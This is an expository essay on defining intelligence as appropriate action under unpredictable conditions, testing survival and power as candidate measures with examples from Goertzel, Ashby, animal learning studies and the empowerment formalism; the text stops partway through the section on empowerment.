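# Defining intelligence by appropriate action, and whether the definition needs a value judgement

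## Why a definition of intelligence needs a measure of appropriate action

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some seventy informal ones, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) still found no definition with wide support. The candidates Chen reviews include IQ test scores, success at complex problems, efficiency of learning and accuracy of prediction.

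Some definitions call a system intelligent to the extent that it acts appropriately when it cannot foresee what will happen. The system can be a person, an animal or a program, or anything else being judged, and its environment is everything it interacts with. This approach is appealing because it requires no assumptions about what the system is made of or how it thinks. But the definition is incomplete until someone specifies which actions count as appropriate and how much better one action is than another.

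In *The Structure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (1993) called the missing measure of appropriate action A. He mentioned survival value and power as two candidates and concluded, without arguing the point at length, that the search for A ends in a value judgement, meaning a judgement that something is good, worthwhile or ought to be pursued. Trying to specify A would test whether he was right.

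### From "correct" to "appropriate"

Goertzel approaches his definition through engineering. He quotes a textbook of automata theory by Aleksander and Hanna, which defines a machine's behaviour as intelligent if, after training in some context, it takes the correct action on new data from the same context. This described the programs of his day well enough, such as chess programs that could generalise only within chess. But in 1993 no machine could walk through the streets of New York, as rats could, even though most people would have said that championship chess took intelligence and the walk did not. The walk required coping with a context that keeps shifting, which a chess program had never had to do.

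He takes the corrected definition from Winkless and Browning's *Robots on your doorstep* (1978), a book about thinking machines that he dates to 1975: "Intelligence is the ability to behave appropriately under unpredictable conditions." This replaces the single context with unpredictable conditions, and "correct" with "appropriately". In the textbook version, the trainer set the standard by supplying information about the desired action with the training data. The new definition is general enough to cover an animal in a forest, which has no trainer, but it no longer includes anything that determines which actions are right.

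Goertzel concedes that appropriateness is "intrinsically subjective", and an experiment he recounts shows how much judgements of it can differ between cultures. Cole, Gay and Sharp asked adults of the Kpelle, a West African people, to sort twenty familiar objects into groups. Western adults tend to put knives with forks and spoons. The Kpelle adults put a knife with an orange, as Western children do, because the knife is used to cut the orange. When asked to sort as a stupid person would, they sorted like Western adults. A Kpelle examiner would therefore mark as stupid the sorting that a Western examiner marks as clever, even if both described the piles in the same way.

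A claim that one system is more intelligent than another has no settled meaning until someone fixes the standard for appropriate action. Chen makes the general point with a requirement from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a scientific replacement for an everyday concept should be exact. A dictionary definition that includes the ability to "learn well" fails this requirement, because "well" can mean one thing for a human and another for a machine. But exactness is not enough. Chen notes that the time taken to run 100 metres would be a perfectly exact definition of intelligence, but a useless one, because it has nothing to do with what people meant by the word. A measure of appropriate action must therefore be exact and also relevant to what people mean by intelligence.

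### System, environment and A

Goertzel's model treats the system S and the environment E as two computers that affect one another. Time runs in steps. Write Sₜ for the state of the system at step t and Eₜ for the state of the environment. Two rules produce each new pair of states from the last one:

Sₜ = f(Sₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁)

Eₜ = g(Sₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁)

The rule f describes how the system responds to its own previous state and its surroundings, and g describes how the surroundings respond to the system and to themselves. Either rule may involve chance.

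A thermostat is a simple example. The system is a heater with its switch, which is either on or off, and the environment is the temperature of a room. Rule f turns the heater on if the room was below 20 degrees at the previous step, and off otherwise. Rule g raises the room's temperature by one degree if the heater was on at the previous step, and lowers it by one if the heater was off. If the room starts at 18 degrees with the heater off, one step later the heater is on and the room is at 17. The temperature then climbs, and eventually swings between 18 and 21 degrees indefinitely.

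Those two rules determine what will happen but don't measure how good it is. Goertzel therefore adds a function, A(Sₜ, Eₜ₋₁), which gives the system's state a higher number the more appropriate it is to the situation. The subscripts differ because the state at step t is the system's response to the environment one step earlier, and A rates that response against the situation that prompted it. The model doesn't represent actions separately. Goertzel counts any part of the system's state that can immediately affect the environment as output, so a measure of appropriate states also measures appropriate actions.

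The effect of Sₜ on the room appears only at the next step, so a measure A that rewards good results, such as survival value, has to score a state by what it is likely to lead to. Whoever writes the measure needs a theory of consequences and a view about which ones matter.

"Unpredictable" needs to be made precise, just as "appropriate" does, and Goertzel discusses it at greater length. His basic idea is that an environment is unpredictable when a lot of information about its past gives only a little about its future. This can be measured by taking histories that look nearly alike and averaging how far apart their results are. A more unpredictable environment is not always a harder test of intelligence, because intelligence would be no use if the past had no bearing on the future. Goertzel's *Chaotic Logic* (1994) places the interesting cases in between, where the details are unpredictable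 but the general structure is roughly predictable. For example, someone crossing a street in New York can predict that taxis will come round the corner, but not which ones. The measure also depends on the creature, and Goertzel remarks that our world might seem as predictable as chess to a being used to 77 dimensions.

### Degrees of intelligence relative to A

Once A is defined, finding the appropriate action becomes an optimisation problem, a search for whatever makes some quantity as large as possible. *Chaotic Logic* describes a person who has a goal and many possible sets of actions, X. Each X has some effectiveness f(X, E), which depends on the environment E. (This f is a score, unrelated to the rule f above.) The person wants the X with the highest score but never has full information about E, so they must first estimate E and then choose the best X for that estimate. They can make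 errors at either step.

Goertzel defines intelligence as "the ability to maximize A under unpredictable conditions". He suggests measuring its degree by multiplying three quantities: how accurately the system maximises A, the proportion of environments in which it does so, and how unpredictable those environments are. Suppose two systems face environments whose unpredictability is 0.5 on some scale. A specialist reaches 90 per cent of the best possible score, but in only a tenth of the environments, so its degree of intelligence is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.045. A generalist reaches 60 per cent in half of them, which gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.15. The generalist is therefore more than three times as intelligent by this measure, which fits Goertzel's aim of rating chess programs below more general systems.

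The comparison depends heavily on the scores A gives to states, as well as the order in which it ranks them. If we raise every score, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the fifth power, the order of the states stays the same, and so does which of any two actions is more appropriate. But a steady 0.9 becomes about 0.59, and a steady 0.6 becomes about 0.08. The specialist now gets roughly 0.030 and the generalist 0.019, which reverses their order. Comparing systems this way therefore requires saying how much better one action is than another, which is much harder than saying that it is better.

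The scheme has other problems. "Proportion of environments" presupposes some way of counting environments. A constant A would make every action equally appropriate and intelligence pointless, so Goertzel's final definition also takes account of how hard A is to optimise. He admitted in 1993 that he saw no way to estimate any actual entity's intelligence by it. In *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*, Goertzel (2002) wrote that formalising the idea "involves a number of arbitrary decisions", and that nobody had yet used the formal versions to calculate or prove anything. The model still shows where A fits in the definition and what it has to do. Every degree of intelligence in the model is a degree *with respect to A*, and the same system has a different degree for each A.

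### Whose goal, and what for

In that 2002 paper Goertzel restates his definition as the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment, replacing "appropriate" with "goal". Legg and Hutter do the same explicitly in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, reasoning that intelligence has to do with success and that success implies an objective, which they call the goal. "Goal" is the more familiar word, but it obscures the distinction, which "appropriate" kept clear, between a measure that an observer uses to judge a system and a goal that the system itself holds.

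Suppose one observer of the thermostat cares about warmth and gives a point whenever the heater is on after a reading below 20 or off after any other reading. The thermostat gets a point at every step. A second observer, who pays the fuel bill, gives a point whenever the heater is off. Once the temperature settles into a regular cycle, the thermostat gets a point on only half its steps, while a broken heater that never comes on gets a point on every step. The observers can agree on every detail of f and g, and on every temperature the room will have, and still rank the two devices in opposite orders. Neither needs to suppose that the thermostat wants anything, just as an examiner can score a child's puzzle test when the child has no interest in the result.

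In *The Definition of Intelligence* (2016), the computer scientist Rich Sutton considers whether a thermostat has a goal of its own. He starts from John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he argues that having a goal is a property of a system's interaction with an observer, and that we should credit a system with a goal when doing so helps us understand its behaviour. Goertzel is similarly permissive in *The Hidden Pattern* (2006), where he says that a system has an implicit goal if it acts as though it were trying to optimise some function. He applies this even to the universe as a whole, and proposes that its goal is to understand itself.

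This makes it easy, perhaps too easy, to attribute a goal to a system. Whatever a system does, it maximises some function, even if only the one that gives the highest score to exactly that behaviour. The broken heater, for example, perfectly maximises "heater off". Sutton's condition that the description be useful rules out some of these functions, but usefulness depends on what the observer is trying to understand. So the observer may still have to choose, even when inferring the goal from behaviour. And even when a system clearly has a goal, as people do, it doesn't follow that the observer should use that goal as A.

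Goals also differ in whether an agent pursues them for their own sake (final goals) or as a means to something else (instrumental goals). Goertzel includes browsing through a library among his examples of what a person may try to do well. Browsing is instrumental for a student looking for a reference, so the number of references found per hour is a suitable measure. But for someone who simply likes libraries, browsing is a final goal, and the same measure would rate their visit a failure even if they enjoyed it.

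A definition from 1991 shows why this matters for A. *The Preliminary Discussions*, an exchange among the advisory board of a workshop that Alex Meystel conducted, takes it as the working definition of intelligence. Much like Winkless and Browning's definition, it describes intelligence as acting appropriately in an uncertain environment. It also defines an appropriate action as one that raises the probability of success, and success as the achievement of subgoals. A subgoal is a goal one has for the sake of another goal. Anyone who scores a system on subgoals can still ask whether they serve the larger goal, which is a question of fact, and what the larger goal is, which the score doesn't show. To use survival or power as A, one has to know whether it is an end or a means to something else.

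### Four claims about A

What Goertzel says about A takes up two short paragraphs, and it contains four separate claims.

He assumes that the values of A are real numbers and says he sees no reason to assume otherwise. There is at least one reason to doubt this, which is that real numbers make any two states comparable and let a gain in one respect cancel a loss in another. Nobody would object to this for one simple standard, such as the temperature of a room. The assumption is harder to defend when ranking the same creatures by survival and by power gives different results, and one tries to merge the two rankings into a single score.

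He writes that "some would say" A should measure the survival value of a state, meaning how much it raises the chance that something persists. Or A might measure the power that the system obtains from an action, where power is the capacity to bring about outcomes. He endorses neither candidate, and earlier in the same chapter he objects to treating good adaptation as intelligence, using the cockroach as his example. We can test each candidate by working it out and seeing whether it gives definite answers, and whether a high score looks anything like intelligence.

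Next he considers the complaint that it may be unfair to give a system its A from outside, since each system may evolve its own during its existence. He replies by asking what it would mean for the system to act intelligently in evolving a measure. Any answer seems to require another measure by which to judge that process. The strength of this reply depends on what happens to A when the system does set it.

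The last claim is "In the end, on some level, one inevitably arrives at a value judgement." The argument for this is incomplete. Even if each measure depends on another until somebody picks one, it doesn't follow that the person who picks judges anything to be good or worth pursuing. A surveyor can work in metres without thinking well of the metre. We therefore need to test whether a definition can avoid choosing A altogether and, if it can't, whether that choice is a value judgement.

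In the introduction to *The Structure of Intelligence*, Goertzel says the book's first aim is to define intelligence in an "objective" way, meaning without reference to any particular culture or species. A definition that leaves A unspecified can meet that aim because it mentions no standard. But nobody can use it to score a rat, a chess program or a Kpelle farmer until they specify A.

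## Using survival as the measure

Survival is an obvious first candidate for A because observers from any culture can usually agree on whether an animal is alive, and a dead animal can't pursue any other aim. To measure survival, someone has to specify what is to survive, for how long, and in which environments. A(Sₜ, Eₜ₋₁) is then the probability that the specified thing still exists at the end of the period, given the state Sₜ and the situation Eₜ₋₁ that prompted it, averaged over those environments.

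Which action counts as appropriate can depend on the period over which survival is measured and on the environment. Suppose a small bird can spend the day feeding on open ground, where a hawk hunts, or hiding in a thicket. It has a 97 per cent chance of living until evening if it feeds and a 99 per cent chance if it hides, so hiding is more appropriate over one day. Over two weeks, a bird that feeds every day has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving (0.97 to the power of 14), while a bird that always hides starves, so feeding is more appropriate. On an island without hawks, the bird has no reason to hide.

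If the bird has a nest with four chicks and a stoat finds it, the parent can flee or fight. If it flees, it survives with probability 0.98 and each chick with probability 0.2. If it fights, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. Fleeing scores higher if only the parent's survival counts, but fighting scores higher if we count copies of its genes. Each chick carries half of the parent's genes, so, leaving later broods aside, the expected number of copies is 0.98 + 4 × ½ × 0.2, or 1.38, if the parent flees, and 0.9 + 4 × ½ × 0.6, or 2.1, if it fights. An ornithologist could estimate these probabilities by watching birds, but couldn't settle that way whether to count the parent or its genes. The engineer James Albus took the propagation of genes as the ultimate goal of living creatures, whereas most writers who define intelligence or adaptation by survival count the individual.

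### Measuring whether something is still alive

In *Design for a Brain*, the English psychiatrist Ross Ashby (1952) tried to explain how a nervous system that works like a machine can produce behaviour that suits an animal's circumstances. Every species has some essential variables, such as pulse rate and body temperature, which must stay within certain limits if the animal is to live. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, but a fall in his systolic blood pressure from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 will soon kill him. Ashby called behaviour adaptive if it keeps these variables within their limits. He preferred this physiological test to asking whether the animal responds "correctly" to a stimulus, because that could only mean doing what the experimenter thinks it ought to do.

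The concentration of blood glucose, for example, should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. If it falls below about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose, and the animal also becomes hungry. If it rises too far, the pancreas releases more insulin, and above 0.18 per cent the kidneys pass glucose into the urine. Ashby applied the same test to learned behaviour. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may stalk it, walk into it, or sit too far away to get warm. An experienced cat sits where its skin is neither too hot nor too cold, and moves when the fire flares up or dies down.

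Ashby's test, as a version of A, gives a state 1 if all the essential variables are within their limits and 0 otherwise, so it can give a definite answer before anything has died. It also seems to take its standard from the animal itself, since one finds the essential variables by disturbing each quantity in turn and watching what follows. The effects of most disturbances pass, but a large change in an essential variable leads to ever greater deviations, until the animal becomes "something very different from what it was originally". But somebody still has to decide which differences matter, since a caterpillar also becomes something very different and nobody counts that as its death.

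Ashby saw that survival might not cover everything people mean by adaptation. According to legend, Archimedes was working on a geometrical diagram when a Roman soldier killed him at Syracuse, and Ashby asked whether the soldier was therefore better adapted. He found the question hard to answer and limited his claim mainly to simpler creatures. Even for them, he set aside behaviour that helps the species continue, which would exclude a bird fighting for its chicks.

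Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, looked for a measure that would apply to any physical system, including a rock or a hurricane as well as a bacterium. They use a viability function, V, which measures a system's "degree of existence" by how narrowly probability is concentrated on a few of its possible states. If p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x at the end of the chosen period, then

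V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

which is the negative of the system's entropy. A system that is certain to be in one particular state has V = 0, the highest possible value. A system that is equally likely to be in any of eight states has V = −3.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert use entropy because very few arrangements of matter are alive. By one estimate, the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium have about 2 to the power of 46 million arrangements for every one that makes a living bacterium. If the probability spreads over a large share of these arrangements, hardly any of it can fall on the living ones, so an organism must keep its entropy low to live. But low entropy doesn't guarantee life. If every starving bird ended up in the same dead state, V would be at its maximum. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge this weakness, and also that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could keep a high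 V while turning from one into the other.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider using the probability that the system is in one of its viable states. This is closer to what we mean by survival, but it requires a list of the viable states, which nobody can draw up even for *E. coli*. Another option is the system's distance from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state in which all net flows have stopped. But a system that exchanges energy with its surroundings may have no such state. They acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function. The scientist also chooses the boundary of the system, the starting probabilities and the timescale, which for humans might be from a tenth of a second to a century.

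### Cockroaches, sequoias and rocks

*What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* (Bruiger, 2021), an essay on artificial general intelligence, defines intelligence in biological terms as the ability to survive. Bruiger accepts the consequence that all living things are "tautologically successful, therefore intelligent". On this definition, every living species is smart enough for its present niche, and an instinct that serves the organism is no less intelligent than reasoning. Bruiger wants to separate organisms, which act on their own behalf, from tools, which have only the intelligence of the people who make and use them, and his definition may be good enough for that. But even if we can tell whether something has survived, a measure that records only survival gives a rat, a farmer and a patch of moss the same score.

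The obvious remedy is to measure survival by degrees, for example by how long a creature lives or how securely its kind persists. This produces a ranking, but often a strange one. The psychologist Robert Sternberg held that intelligent thought serves the goals of adapting to an environment, shaping it, or selecting a different one. One attraction of this view is that an examiner can judge a Kpelle farmer by how well he manages in his own surroundings rather than by how he sorts knives and oranges. In *Structure of Intelligence*, Goertzel objected that cockroaches are extremely well adapted to their surroundings, probably better than people are to theirs. If so, being well adapted doesn't make a creature intelligent. Sternberg answered that the components of intelligence, such as the ability to deal with novelty, are the same in every culture, and only the ways people use them differ. But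 this answer works only if those components, rather than success in adapting, make someone intelligent.

The cockroach objection assumes that we already know cockroaches are less intelligent than people. Someone who defends survival as the measure could deny this, but the measure, though exact, would then have little to do with what people mean by intelligence, as in Chen's example of the 100 metres. Adding Goertzel's requirement that an intelligent system do well in a large proportion of environments does not obviously help, since cockroaches thrive in forests, sewers and heated kitchens.

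Frosini (2008), in *Does intelligence imply contradiction?*, gives the most literal version of the definition and defends it. He works with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and all update together at each step by a fixed rule. An observer is a function that takes the whole grid and returns a state for some entity and a state for its environment. It returns 0 when it doesn't detect the entity. The entity's lifetime is an unbroken run of steps in which the observer detects it, and its intelligence is the number of steps in that run minus one. Frosini's example is a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid until it hits a block. The observer detects it at fifteen successive steps, so its intelligence is 14.

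The definition is simple enough to use in proofs. Goertzel said in 2002 that nobody had yet proved anything with the formal versions of his own definition. Suppose an observer can distinguish three states of an entity and four of its environment, which makes twelve combinations, and that the environment always changes in the same way after the same combination. Frosini proves that an entity with a finite life and an intelligence above 12 must at some point respond differently to what looks to the observer like the same situation. In more than twelve steps, some combination must occur twice. If the entity always responded to it in the same way, the steps between the two occurrences would repeat forever, and its life would not be finite. Frosini calls such an entity contradictory, and concludes that sufficiently intelligent things must appear contradictory to any observer with limited powers.

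A giant sequoia can live for three thousand years, so the definition appears to make it far more intelligent than a man. Frosini replies that the comparison uses the wrong model. We judge a chess player in a world where the threats are her opponent's moves, not by her metabolism and immune system. He says we should likewise compare the man and the tree in a world whose dangers are the kinds of things humans regard as problems. If the two compete directly for survival, the man can easily destroy the sequoia and outlive it.

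This gives the expected ranking, but only because Frosini chose the contest with that ranking in mind. A tree would win a contest over who can stand through a century of winters without shelter. Frosini also allows "survival" to mean remaining a player in any game, and suggests treating the number of puzzles someone solves in a mathematical competition as the length of a life. Any whole-number score can become a lifetime this way. He challenges critics to find a kind of intelligence that can't be reduced to survival, but they can't succeed on these terms, because the reduction puts no limit on what can earn a score. "Survival" then means only scoring well, and the rules of the game determine which actions count as appropriate.

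*Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for AI based on survival. It first describes the members of a species entering a room one at a time to answer a question. Anyone who answers wrongly vanishes, and the species passes if somebody answers correctly before the population runs out. The paper then drops the population limit to define the Survival Game, in which a subject keeps trying until it finds the correct solution. A subject is more intelligent at the task if it fails fewer times on average before succeeding, and if the number of failures has a lower variance, meaning that it differs less from one case to another. Suppose one solver always fails twice before succeeding, while another succeeds at once nine times out of ten and fails twenty times on the tenth. Both average two failures, but the variance is 0 for the first and 36 for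 the second, so the first counts as more intelligent.

Zhan and colleagues call a subject autonomous if the average and variance of its number of failures are both finite, capable if only the average is, and limited if neither is. They treat the number of failures from blindly trying every possibility as infinite. In their test on recognizing handwritten digits, a simple linear classifier was limited, a basic neural network was capable, and a network designed for images was close to autonomous. They describe the method as objective because it applies to any species and lets researchers choose the task. But whoever chooses the task and its correct answers has chosen A. For tasks where checking every attempt would be impractical, such as writing, they count failures until the system produces an answer that a human wrote. The final version of the game also doesn't require anything to survive,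 because it lets a subject keep trying after it fails, and an animal can't try again after a fatal mistake.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert have a better way of dealing with the sequoia, though they don't present it as a definition of intelligence. They ask how much of a system's survival depends on the information it has about its environment. They compare its viability with what it would be if someone scrambled that information. If we swap rocks between fields, they are no more likely to crumble within a year. If we move hurricanes to other stretches of warm ocean, they will be in much the same condition an hour later. But a bird that has hidden food and remembers where will be more likely to die within a year if we put it in a random part of the forest.

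We can put numbers on this by adding a few assumptions to one of their examples. Food is in one of two places, with equal probability, and an animal knows which. If it finds the food, it stays in a single living state, and otherwise it ends up in one of eight equally likely dead states. With its information intact, it always eats, and V is 0. With the information scrambled, it finds the food half the time, and V falls to −2.5. The information is therefore worth 2.5 bits of viability to the animal. If the animal also has a thousand bits of information about things that don't affect its survival, scrambling those bits doesn't change V.

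This comparison separates things that are merely durable from creatures that last because they use information. Being moved to another suitable grove would presumably harm a sequoia less than a move would harm the bird. The cockroach is harder to dismiss, because it detects approaching predators by tiny movements of the air and wouldn't live long if someone scrambled those signals. But the comparison also changes the definition. Survival is still the standard of success, while intelligence is now the contribution that information makes to survival, so two equally secure creatures can have very different scores.

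### Whether more capable creatures survive better

If survival were a good guide to intelligence, one might expect animals that do well on other tests of ability to live longer or leave more young. Researchers can only investigate this if they measure ability separately, because defining intelligence as survival makes it true by definition that more intelligent animals survive better. The studies therefore start with a learning task, a brain measurement or a test score, and then compare the results with deaths and births.

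In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki (2003) studied fruit flies they had bred for learning ability. In each generation, they gave the flies two fruit jellies, one of which contained bitter quinine. Later they offered the same jellies without quinine and bred only from eggs laid on the jelly that had never been bitter. Over the generations, the flies became better at learning which jelly to avoid. But when food was short, their larvae competed less well against a standard strain than the larvae of unselected flies did. The larvae had this disadvantage even if they never had a use for their ability to learn.

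Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies bred for learning lived about 15 per cent less long than unselected flies. In the same study, flies bred for long life learned almost 40 per cent less well than ordinary flies early in life, although the difference disappeared with age. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports a similar loss in flies that had evolved to cope with poor food. If intelligence is measured by lifespan or resistance to hunger, the slower learners in these experiments were the more intelligent flies.

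Better learning doesn't always come with a disadvantage. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps bred to learn quickly, which lived as long as other wasps and produced as many offspring. The only sign of a disadvantage was that their learning slowly declined after the selection stopped. Learning can also help animals in ways that have little to do with staying alive. Brian Hollis and Kawecki forced male fruit flies, which normally compete for females, into monogamy. The New York Times (2014) reported that after a few dozen generations the flies had become worse at learning. This suggests that competition for mates had helped to maintain their ability to learn.

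Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for large or small brains relative to their bodies, and in 2013 they reported a 9 per cent difference in relative brain size after two generations. Large-brained females did better at a numerical learning task, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts, by 20 per cent in males and 8 per cent in females, and produced fewer offspring. The team later released about 4,800 marked guppies into artificial streams with a predator, where large-brained females survived 13.5 per cent better than small-brained ones, while brain size made no difference to males' survival. In tanks without predators, the large-brained fish had 22 per cent shorter lifespans. An observer who uses survival as A would have to call large-brained females more intelligent than small-brained ones in the stream and less intelligent in the tank. The definition allows this because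 it is relative to the environment, but few people would say that a fish becomes less intelligent when someone removes its predators.

The evidence from birds and humans better supports survival as a measure. *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* (Sol et al., 2007) compared 236 bird species and found lower adult mortality in those with larger brains for their body size. This fits the idea that a large brain helps an animal cope with unfamiliar dangers. But the correlation across species could also arise because long-lived birds have more time to grow a large brain and more years to benefit from it.

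Catherine Calvin and colleagues (2017) followed 65,765 people born in Scotland in 1936, nearly all of whom had taken the same intelligence test at age 11. By 2015, each additional standard deviation in the childhood score (15 points on the usual IQ scale) went with a death rate 28 per cent lower from respiratory disease, 25 per cent lower from coronary heart disease and 24 per cent lower from stroke. For cancers unrelated to smoking, the rate was only about 4 per cent lower. This suggests that part of the benefit came from avoiding cigarettes, and so depended on living at a time when they were widely sold. Differences in wealth, or in health before the test, may explain another part. Most of these deaths came long after people had finished having children, so the extra years probably did little to spread their genes.

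Survival and other measures of ability therefore agree in some environments and disagree in others, so defenders of survival can't justify it as a convenient stand-in for whatever learning tasks and IQ tests measure. The disagreement doesn't prove that survival is the wrong A, because they can always say that the other tests are at fault.

### Plants

Some biologists use a definition of this kind. In *Aspects of Plant Intelligence* (2003), the plant biologist Anthony Trewavas borrowed a definition of intelligence as "adaptively variable behaviour within the lifetime of the individual". He counts a plant's behaviour as adaptive when it raises the plant's fitness, which is roughly its success in surviving and leaving offspring. One of his examples is dodder, a parasitic plant that winds itself around a host. When experimenters tie pieces of dodder to hawthorns, the pieces tend to coil around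 well-nourished hawthorns and grow away from poor ones, before taking any food from the host. Trewavas sees this as an intelligent choice about where to invest resources. A long life alone doesn't meet his definition, because the behaviour has to vary with circumstances.

Richard Firn replied in 2004 that it is misleading to treat a plant as an individual in the way we treat an animal. Its shoots and roots respond largely to local conditions, and it can survive losing many of them. As with the bird, one can't assess fitness without knowing what has to survive, which for a tree could be the branch, the whole tree or the group of genetically identical stems that share its roots. In 2007, thirty-six plant scientists led by Amedeo Alpi published a letter against the related field of "plant neurobiology". They pointed out that plants have no neurons, synapses or brain, and saw little value in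 the analogy.

The two sides almost entirely agree about what dodder does, but the critics think intelligence requires a certain kind of mechanism or individual. Trewavas thinks it is enough for behaviour to vary in ways that help the organism. If an experiment showed that dodder chooses its hosts less well than he believed, this would count against calling the plant intelligent by his definition. But even a perfect record of good choices wouldn't persuade a critic who thinks those choices are fixed responses that evolved long ago by natural selection.

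### Whether evolution supplies the standard

So far a person has always chosen survival as the standard. A biologist might object that nobody needs to choose it, because natural selection has been testing organisms by it for billions of years. But natural selection favours genes that cause more copies of themselves to exist, not the survival of individuals as such, and these genes sometimes harm the organism that carries them. For example, some mice carry a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype, which a male with one copy passes to more than 90 per cent of his offspring instead of the normal half. Mice that inherit two copies often die before birth, and males that survive with two are sterile.

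The psychologist Keith Stanovich applies this to people in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). We inherited desires that led our ancestors to reproduce, but we can satisfy them without reproducing. A couple who use contraception, for example, may get what they want from sex without passing on their genes. Stanovich argues that when people's interests conflict with those of their genes, it is rational for them to serve their own. If we take gene propagation as A, the couple are acting stupidly, and the more effective their contraception, the more stupidly they are acting. If we take the couple's own survival as A, their decision may be sensible, but we are then using a different standard from the one that shaped them through evolution.

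Even when what benefits the genes also benefits the organism, a history of selection explains why a trait exists but doesn't show that its effects are good. When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. Males that did this left more young, which is why lions still do it. We can accept this explanation without concluding that killing cubs is good. And an effect that helped an animal's ancestors may not help the animal itself. A strong appetite for sugar and fat was useful when both were scarce, but it makes many people ill now that both are cheap.

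Philosophers of biology such as Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander reply that selection does create standards of a sort. They define a trait's function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping noise, but we have hearts because our ancestors' hearts pumped, so pumping is their function. On this view, a heart that can't pump is failing to do what it is supposed to do, whatever anybody thinks about it. The same goes for behaviour. A frog snaps at small dark spots because, in the past, the spots were usually flies, and frogs that ate flies did better. If it snaps at a lead pellet, it has made a mistake by a standard set by selection, not by an observer.

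If this is right, A could measure how well an organism's traits perform their functions, but the approach applies only to things with a history of selection. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject it because they want a theory that also covers non-living systems and newly designed organisms. *The Natural Philosophy of Economic Information* notes that they deliberately leave evolution out of their account. A defender can answer that designers and learning also select some effects over others, and so create functions. But a machine's functions would then depend on what its designers wanted.

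The more important limitation is that functions support only relative judgements, which state how well something meets a standard without endorsing the standard. A vet who says that a dog's heart is working properly is making a judgement of this kind, and could say the same of a tapeworm's hooks while preparing to kill the tapeworm. In this sense, the lion that kills cubs is also functioning well. We can therefore use theories of function to determine what would count as success for a trait, given its history, but they give no reason to treat that success as the measure of intelligence.

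They also disagree about what counts as success. Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno (2009) hold that a trait has a function because of what it contributes now to maintaining the organism that has it, not because of its history. A honeybee that stings a mammal to defend the hive usually dies. For Millikan and Neander, the sting has done what it was supposed to do. If a trait's function is to keep its own bearer alive, the sting has done the opposite, unless we count the hive as the organism. We would have to decide what is supposed to survive before we could choose between these verdicts.

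Kolchinsky and Wolpert give a different reason for preferring survival, one that doesn't rely on evolution. A system almost always has to keep existing to achieve whatever goal we attribute to it, so viability should be part of nearly any measure of success. The honeybee is an exception, as is the parent bird that dies defending its chicks. However, this argument makes survival valuable as a means to other goals, and the length of a life is a poor guide to how much anyone can do with it. A man who lies unconscious for twenty years survives all that time but can bring about almost none of the things he wanted to live for.

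## Using power as the measure

Goertzel's second candidate for A is the amount of power that a system obtains from an action. The unconscious man would score very low on this measure, however long he lived. Goertzel doesn't define power, though, and political theorists have used the word in different ways.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defined a man's power as "his present means, to obtain some future apparent good". He counted strength, eloquence, riches and friends among these means. By this definition, a castaway alone on an island can have power if she has a knife and knows how to fish. The good need only be "apparent", so she decides what is good, but the definition makes power an instrumental goal, a means to other ends.

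In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl held that one person has power over another to the extent that the first can get the second to do something he wouldn't otherwise do. He measured this power as the difference between two probabilities. Suppose a student has a 1 per cent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays if his professor merely mentions it, and a 99 per cent chance if the professor threatens to fail him. The professor's power over the student's reading is 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. The castaway has no power in this sense. A farmer who digs a well gains power by Hobbes's definition, but by Dahl's she gains it only if her neighbours want the water enough to do things for her.

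On either definition, we can score an action by how much power the system has afterwards or by how much it has gained. For a system choosing between actions in one situation, both scores rank the actions in the same order, because they differ only by the power the system started with. But they can rank different systems differently. An heir who loses half of a large fortune has lost power, but still has more than a street trader who doubles a small one.

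### Empowerment

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted a single measure that would suit any animal or machine. A bacterium lives longer where there is more sugar, a chimpanzee with higher status has more choice of mates, and a person with more money has more opportunities. They argued that each of these creatures gains options. They also pointed to the board game Othello, in which players made a breakthrough in strategy when they discovered the importance of mobility, the number of moves open to a player.

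Counting actions is not enough, because two actions can have the same result, and one action can have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat actions as signals that pass through the environment to the agent's own sensors. Write U for a sequence of n actions and Y for what the agent observes after the last one. The mutual information between them is

I(U; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | U)

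H(Y) is the uncertainty about the observation, in bits, before we know which actions the agent takes. H(Y | U) is the uncertainty that remains once we know. The difference is the amount of information about the actions that reaches the sensors. It depends on p(u), the probability of each sequence of actions, and empowerment, 𝔈, is the largest value that any choice of these probabilities can give:

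𝔈 = max I(U; Y), over all p(u)

Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a communication channel. The agent doesn't have to choose its actions with these probabilities, because empowerment measures what it could do.

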